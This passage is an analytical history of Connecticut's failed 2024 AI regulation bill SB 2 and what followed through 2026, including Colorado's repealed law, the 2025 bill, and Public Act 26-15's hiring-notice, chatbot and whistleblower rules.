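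Lamont argued on economic grounds that AI start-ups would go to Georgia or Texas. He had founded a cable television company in the 1980s and still saw himself as part of "the startup world". According to Christopher Keating's Hartford Courant article, reprinted in the Connecticut House Democrats' *Press Clips* (2024), Lamont said founders had told him they might start their companies in Georgia if they were more likely to be sued in Connecticut. The state's Department of Economic and Community Development had also warned that the rules could hold back young companies.

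This argument looks weaker given what the bill covered. Its duties applied to companies doing business in Connecticut and protected people who lived there. A start-up that moved to Atlanta but kept selling hiring software to employers in Hartford would have had the same duties as before. It could have escaped them only by giving up its Connecticut customers, which it could have done without moving. The CTA complained about this scope, writing that the obligations would "reach far beyond Connecticut". The bill also barred private lawsuits, so a founder would have had to worry only about suits from the attorney general.

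The fear still has some basis. A new company often finds its first customers near home, and a founder choosing between states may go by a state's reputation without reading the definitions in its laws. Legislators from Georgia and Texas were in Maroney's group, but neither state had passed such a law.

Supporters also cited business owners. Matthew Wallace, who ran VRSim, a Connecticut training company, said businesses liked certainty and that the bill would "foster growth, not inhibit it". Looney thought a stable set of rules was better for business than none. They may have been right, particularly about companies whose customers are nervous about buying AI. But Wallace was one chief executive, and a training company probably had less to fear from the bill than one that screened tenants or borrowers. Both sides relied on anecdotes, and neither estimated how many companies would come, stay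 or leave.

Bergman argued in April that discrimination in housing, jobs and banking was already illegal, whether a person or a machine did it. This is true, and perhaps the best argument against the company rules. The reply is that existing law mostly works after someone has noticed the harm and complained, and a job applicant who does not know that software scored her has little reason to complain. Under SB 2, she would have been told, and larger employers would have had to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The bill would therefore have added to existing law, though whether the addition was worth the paperwork is a fair question.

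Lamont also called the bill too much, too soon. Lazzaro reports that Lamont complained that legislators would have to push it through within days, after two weeks of intense rewriting. Much of that rewriting was an attempt to satisfy him and the business groups, so his own objections had partly caused the problem. Duff replied that Congress had declined to regulate the internet in the 1990s to protect a young industry, and that consumers had lost privacy as a result. The comparison supports having some rules early, but it does not show that these were the right ones. Lamont does not seem to have said publicly which version of the company rules he would have signed.

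Lamont and Maroney largely agreed on deepfakes. Lamont supported a smaller bill, then pending, against AI-generated pornography and deceptive election material. Supporters of SB 2 could hardly object to its substance, since they had emphasized deepfakes in arguing for their own bill. But a separate bill would have taken away the most popular part of SB 2, and the remaining rules for companies were much less likely to pass on their own.

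### Why Ritter did not call the bill

On the night of the Senate vote, Ritter praised Maroney as a legislator and said, "We're stuck between him and the governor." He suggested that he might call the bill for a vote unless the governor's staff said outright, "We would veto the bill." Lamont disliked threatening vetoes openly, and Ritter could have spared him from doing so by keeping the bill off the floor. But Ritter was no longer willing to block the bill when the governor's staff only hinted at a veto. If the House was going to drop a priority of the Senate Democrats, Lamont would have to take responsibility.

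The bill went onto the House calendar on 25 April and stayed there. Republicans filed eight amendments, which the House never took up. Lamont then made his threat to Ritter explicit. CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) says the Connecticut Post reported the threat on Tuesday 7 May, the day before the session ended. By late that morning, Maroney had conceded that the bill would not advance, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024), which blamed a "standoff" between Ritter and Lamont.

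According to Keating, House leaders reasoned that debating a bill Lamont was going to veto would have wasted time. The Senate had needed more than four hours for SB 2, the House had eight amendments waiting, and dozens of other bills were competing for the last two days. Ritter said on the final night that there were "some bills you can't do because of time", but he was speaking of the session's failures in general. SB 2 had been on the House calendar for almost two weeks, so a lack of time cannot fully explain why the House never voted; the veto threat made the bill not worth the time that was left.

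The House might well have passed the bill, which needed 76 votes if every member voted. Ballotpedia's *2024 Connecticut legislative session* counts 97 House Democrats in January 2024, with one seat vacant, so Ritter could have lost 21 of them and still passed it without Republican votes. The Connecticut General Assembly's record lists 71 Democratic sponsors, of whom at most 24 were senators and at least 47 were House members. Some of those House sponsors, though, would presumably have reconsidered voting against their own governor six months before an election.

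Overriding a veto would have been much harder. The Senate had passed the bill with 24 votes, exactly the number needed for an override, so the override would have failed if one Democrat had been absent or unwilling. In the House, where an override needed 101 votes, supporters would have needed every Democrat and four Republicans, or three Republicans if a Democrat had filled the vacant seat. Several House Republicans had voted for the bill in the Judiciary Committee, but so had the Republican senators Kissel and Harding, who later voted against it on the Senate floor.

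In the November 2024 election, Democrats won 102 House seats and 25 Senate seats, one more in each chamber than they needed to override a veto. For the first time since Lamont took office in 2019, they could override him without Republican help, but Craven (2024) reported in *Despite national losses, Democrats gain veto-proof majority in Connecticut* that neither side expected them to do so.

On the night the Senate passed the bill, Maroney acknowledged that it might not become law that year but said the states had worked together on it. When the session ended at midnight on 8 May, he told the Associated Press that it was "disappointing Connecticut is losing its chance to lead in the AI space", as Newsday (2024) reported. Colorado's legislature passed its own version that week. Maroney promised to return in 2025 with a "better bill" and a "bigger coalition", according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut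 AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*.

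## What became of the same rules after May 2024 (to December 2026)

The Associated Press' *Connecticut lawmakers adjourn session, fail to pass AI regulations* (2024) described Maroney as optimistic about the 2025 session, but Lamont did not sign rules for companies until May 2026, and those rules left out most of what SB 2 would have required. The deepfake and training provisions had far fewer opponents but were also slow to pass, and Connecticut apparently still had no ban on election deepfakes in December 2026.

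### Deepfakes and training

The smaller bill that Lamont favoured in 2024 died along with SB 2. It was probably House Bill 5450, which would have banned certain deceptive AI-made material in the 90 days before an election. Plural Policy's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Deceptive Synthetic Media And Elections* (2024) shows that the bill cleared the Judiciary Committee on 22 April, the same day as SB 2, and went onto the House calendar the next day. The House never voted on it. According to the law firm Steptoe, HB 5421, a separate bill on intimate images made or altered with AI, also died. The governor's support evidently could not get a narrow bill through in the last two weeks of a short session, so taking the deepfake rules out of SB 2 might not have saved them.

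Sharing synthetic intimate images without consent became a state crime on 1 October 2025, almost 17 months after SB 2 died. CT Mirror (2025), a nonprofit news site, reports that legislators put the new crime in the budget bill. The law refers to "synthetically created" images and does not mention AI, so it could also cover fakes made in other ways. The delay probably mattered less after May 2025, when President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made sharing such deepfakes a federal crime.

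A 2026 bill, HB 5312, would also let victims sue. According to an opinion article in CT Mirror (2026), it was on the consent calendar on 5 May. A chamber votes on the bills on this calendar together, without debate, and usually passes them.

The election ban did worse: Lamont had backed one in 2024, but three sessions in a row ended without it. The committee that handles elections approved another version in March 2025, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but CT Mirror's list of the AI measures that became law that year does not include it. The committee's 2026 bill returned to the House calendar on 20 April, and LegiScan's *CT HB05342* (2026) records that it "died in chamber".

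AI training did better. The 2025 budget bill authorised $500,000 for an online AI academy, about ten times the estimated yearly cost of SB 2's version. Another $100,000 went to AI training at Boys and Girls Clubs, including $25,000 for the club in Milford, Maroney's home town.

The 2026 law required the state colleges' board to establish a Connecticut AI Academy by the end of that year, 18 months after SB 2's deadline. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) adds that from January 2027 everyone who claims unemployment benefits will get a notice about the academy's courses. SB 2's three certificate subjects were also kept, with a deadline of July 2027. SB 2's plans for high-performance computing and a health research collaborative became only topics that unpaid fellows of the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering would study if legislative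 leaders asked.

### Colorado's law

Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205 the week SB 2 died. CBIA called the two bills "nearly identical". Both would have made companies guard against algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions. Colorado's also required organisations using high-risk AI to manage its risks, according to *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, an analysis by the law firm Constangy.

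Governor Jared Polis, who like Lamont was a Democrat with doubts about his state's bill, signed it while expressing "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. Colorado then had until February 2026 to improve the law before it took effect. Looney had proposed much the same for SB 2, telling senators that refinements could come later.

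Colorado's legislators tried to amend the law in the 2025 session but could not agree on the improvements, and the state later delayed its start to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce it that summer in any case.

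On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) pointed out that the 2024 law will therefore never take effect. The replacement still covers many kinds of important decision, but DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It mostly requires notice, record-keeping and human review. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). No company had been required to comply with either law by early December 2026.

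This history gives some support to Lamont's complaint that SB 2 was too much, too soon. Colorado had two years to write a version of the rules it was willing to enforce, and it ended up removing their central duty.

It is much weaker evidence for Lamont's warning about start-ups. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry feared companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. But the law never took effect, so nobody could measure how many would have stayed away. And Texas, one of the two states where Lamont expected Connecticut's start-ups to go, had passed its own, narrower law on private companies' use of AI by July 2025.

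Maroney's hope that many states would adopt the shared draft also looks less realistic in hindsight. Virginia's legislature passed a bill with similar goals, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Passing SB 2 might have made a difference, because Colorado would not have been defending its law alone, but Connecticut might equally have spent two years postponing its own law.

### Connecticut's 2025 bill

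Maroney's 2025 bill, also numbered SB 2, started with similar duties. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025) describes a committee text that required developers, deployers and a new group, "integrators", to use reasonable care from October 2026.

The Senate removed those duties before passing the bill. Craven (2025), in *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*, reports that Senate Democrats spent 14 May looking for a compromise with Republicans and took out the ban on algorithmic discrimination. The bill then passed 32 to 4. Democrats held 25 seats, so at least seven Republicans voted for it. Every Republican had opposed SB 2 the year before. Winfield voted yes but said the bill now had "a glaring hole in it".

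The remaining rules mainly required companies to inform people. A company would have had to notify someone before using AI in a consequential decision about them, give the main reasons if the decision went against them, and let them correct wrong data. The person could have appealed only if the decision relied on wrong data. The revised analysis by the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research also shows that insurance and health care were no longer on the list of consequential decisions, so the bill would not have covered Anwar's example of instant insurance denials.

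Lamont still threatened a veto. He worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations" and thought Connecticut's would be stricter and broader than most. His chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, argued that a state with 1% of the US population should not be among the first few to act, and that the bill would tell companies "you can't innovate here". The objection about innovation does not fit the Senate's final text, which did not ban any systems or require anyone to reduce their risks, though O'Keefe may have had the earlier text in mind. Ritter said he would "love to run the bill" if the Senate had reached a deal with the administration, but it had not, and the House did not vote.

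The concessions in 2025 were much larger than those in 2024, and they won over most Senate Republicans but not Governor Lamont. He evidently objected to more than impact assessments and the threat of discrimination lawsuits. He did not want Connecticut to have its own broad AI law that early, even one about disclosure.

A few related rights did become law in 2025 through a privacy bill, SB 1295. According to CT Mirror, people can opt out of having automated systems use their personal data for significant decisions, such as those about housing and insurance. They can also question such decisions and, for housing, correct wrong information before the company reconsiders. Like the opt-out notice in SB 2, these rights may do little for job applicants. Another 2025 bill, SB 1484, addressed discrimination against employees by software, but it did not get past the Judiciary Committee.

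### What the 2026 law requires

Maroney's next attempt, Senate Bill 5, became law as Public Act 26-15, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The Senate passed it 32 to 4 on 21 April and the House 131 to 17 on 1 May, according to International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. Lamont signed it on 27 May.

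Of SB 2's rules on consequential decisions, the act keeps mainly the notice, and only for employment.

| | SB 2 (Senate version, 2024) | The 2025 bill (as the Senate passed it) | Public Act 26-15 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No House vote | No House vote | Became law |
| Decisions covered | Jobs, education, finance, housing, insurance, health care, legal and government services, criminal justice | Jobs, education, loans, housing, legal and government services | Jobs |
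| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No | No |
| Risk programme and impact assessment | Yes, with an exemption for some small employers | No | No |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for a refusal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Appeal | Yes | Only over wrong data | No |
| Start of these duties | February 2026 | October 2026 | October 2027 |

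From 1 October 2027, an employer that uses software as a substantial factor in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal must give the person written notice before making the decision. The notice must name the product and explain its purpose, what kinds of personal data it will analyse, where the data came from and how the software will assess them. Vendors of software for such decisions must give employers the information they need for the notice, and can agree by contract to take over the employer's duties. The rules do not cover decisions about scheduling and productivity monitoring.

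In the earlier example, a 60-person firm and a 30-person firm reject a woman from New Haven because software gave her a low score. Under the act, both would have to notify her in advance, since it has no exemption for small employers. Neither would have to check the software for bias, hear an appeal or tell her why she was rejected, so she might never find out if the software had her qualifications wrong.

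The definition of covered software is also narrower than in 2024. A substantial factor is now one that "meaningfully alters the outcome", while under SB 2 it only had to be capable of altering the outcome. An employer could decide that its managers would have chosen the same people without the software and send no notice, which is close to the catch-22 that Scherer described in the committee version of SB 2.

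The act is tougher on trade secrets than the committee version. Companies can withhold trade secrets and information that other laws protect, but not whatever they consider "proprietary". If they withhold something, they must say so and explain why. Only the attorney general can enforce the employment rules. For violations through the end of 2027, the attorney general may first give a company 60 days to correct the problem, but does not have to.

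The law firm Holland & Knight notes that the act requires no risk assessments and does not address "algorithmic discrimination". But the act does amend Connecticut's older law against employment discrimination. Since October 2026, an employer cannot defend itself against a complaint by saying that it used software, and the human rights commission or a court may consider how well the employer tested for bias and what it did about the results. This makes explicit, for employers, what Lamont's office argued about existing law in 2024. It also gives employers a reason to test but does not require it, an approach that will probably work better on large employers with lawyers than on small ones that assume the vendor has checked.

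Most of the act covers subjects that SB 2 did not. From January 2027, operators of AI companions (chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user) must have a way to detect signs of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence and refer the user to help. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. For users under 18, they need safeguards against sexual or romantic conversations and against tricks that keep a child talking, such as acting lonely when the child wants to leave.

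Employers that file the federal notice required before mass layoffs must now also tell the state whether the layoffs are related to AI or other new technology. This requirement came from the 2025 bill. The answers may produce useful figures, but employers decide for themselves what counts as related.

Under the whistleblower rules, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations may not punish safety staff for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. One such risk is a model helping someone make a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Any of these companies with revenue above $500 million must also set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 2027. The maximum fine of $1,000 per violation is negligible for a company that large, so the attorney general's power to seek a court order matters more.

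Two ideas from the 2024 debate also return in a weaker form. Large providers of generative AI must embed data in images, audio and video to show where the content came from, as far as this is commercially and technically reasonable. A pilot programme will let the state approve up to five independent organisations to check AI models, whereas Consumer Reports had wanted outside assessments to be compulsory.

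### What changed for Lamont, and the pressure from Washington

In 2024 Lamont had wanted the states to act together. When he signed the 2026 act, he said that "it is time for the states to take action" and mentioned no joint effort with other governors, though he was talking mainly about social media and children (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). The law firm BCLP thinks worries about children online probably helped the act to pass. That seems right, since child safety was the popular part of the 2026 act, as deepfakes had been of SB 2.

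The bill was also much closer to what the governor wanted. His office helped write it, and it left out the reasonable-care duty and the impact assessments. He accepted notices about AI in hiring, although in 2025 he had been ready to veto a broader bill that included them. By then several other states had AI laws, so Connecticut would no longer be the first.

Maroney said the act would shield residents "from potential bias in the hiring process". That overstates the protection, because employers don't have to look for bias. He also said the act struck the right balance between protection and innovation, and Lamont described it in similar terms.

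Meanwhile, President Trump had come out against state AI laws. In 2025 he backed a ten-year ban on them in the federal budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. He warned states again that December. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists an executive order against state AI laws among the complications in Colorado.

There is little sign that this pressure changed Connecticut's act. The Senate passed it four months after the December warning, and its sponsors justified it by citing federal inaction. The pressure may have discouraged legislators from bringing back the broader duties, but the Senate had already dropped them in May 2025. Other states also went ahead, as the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June.
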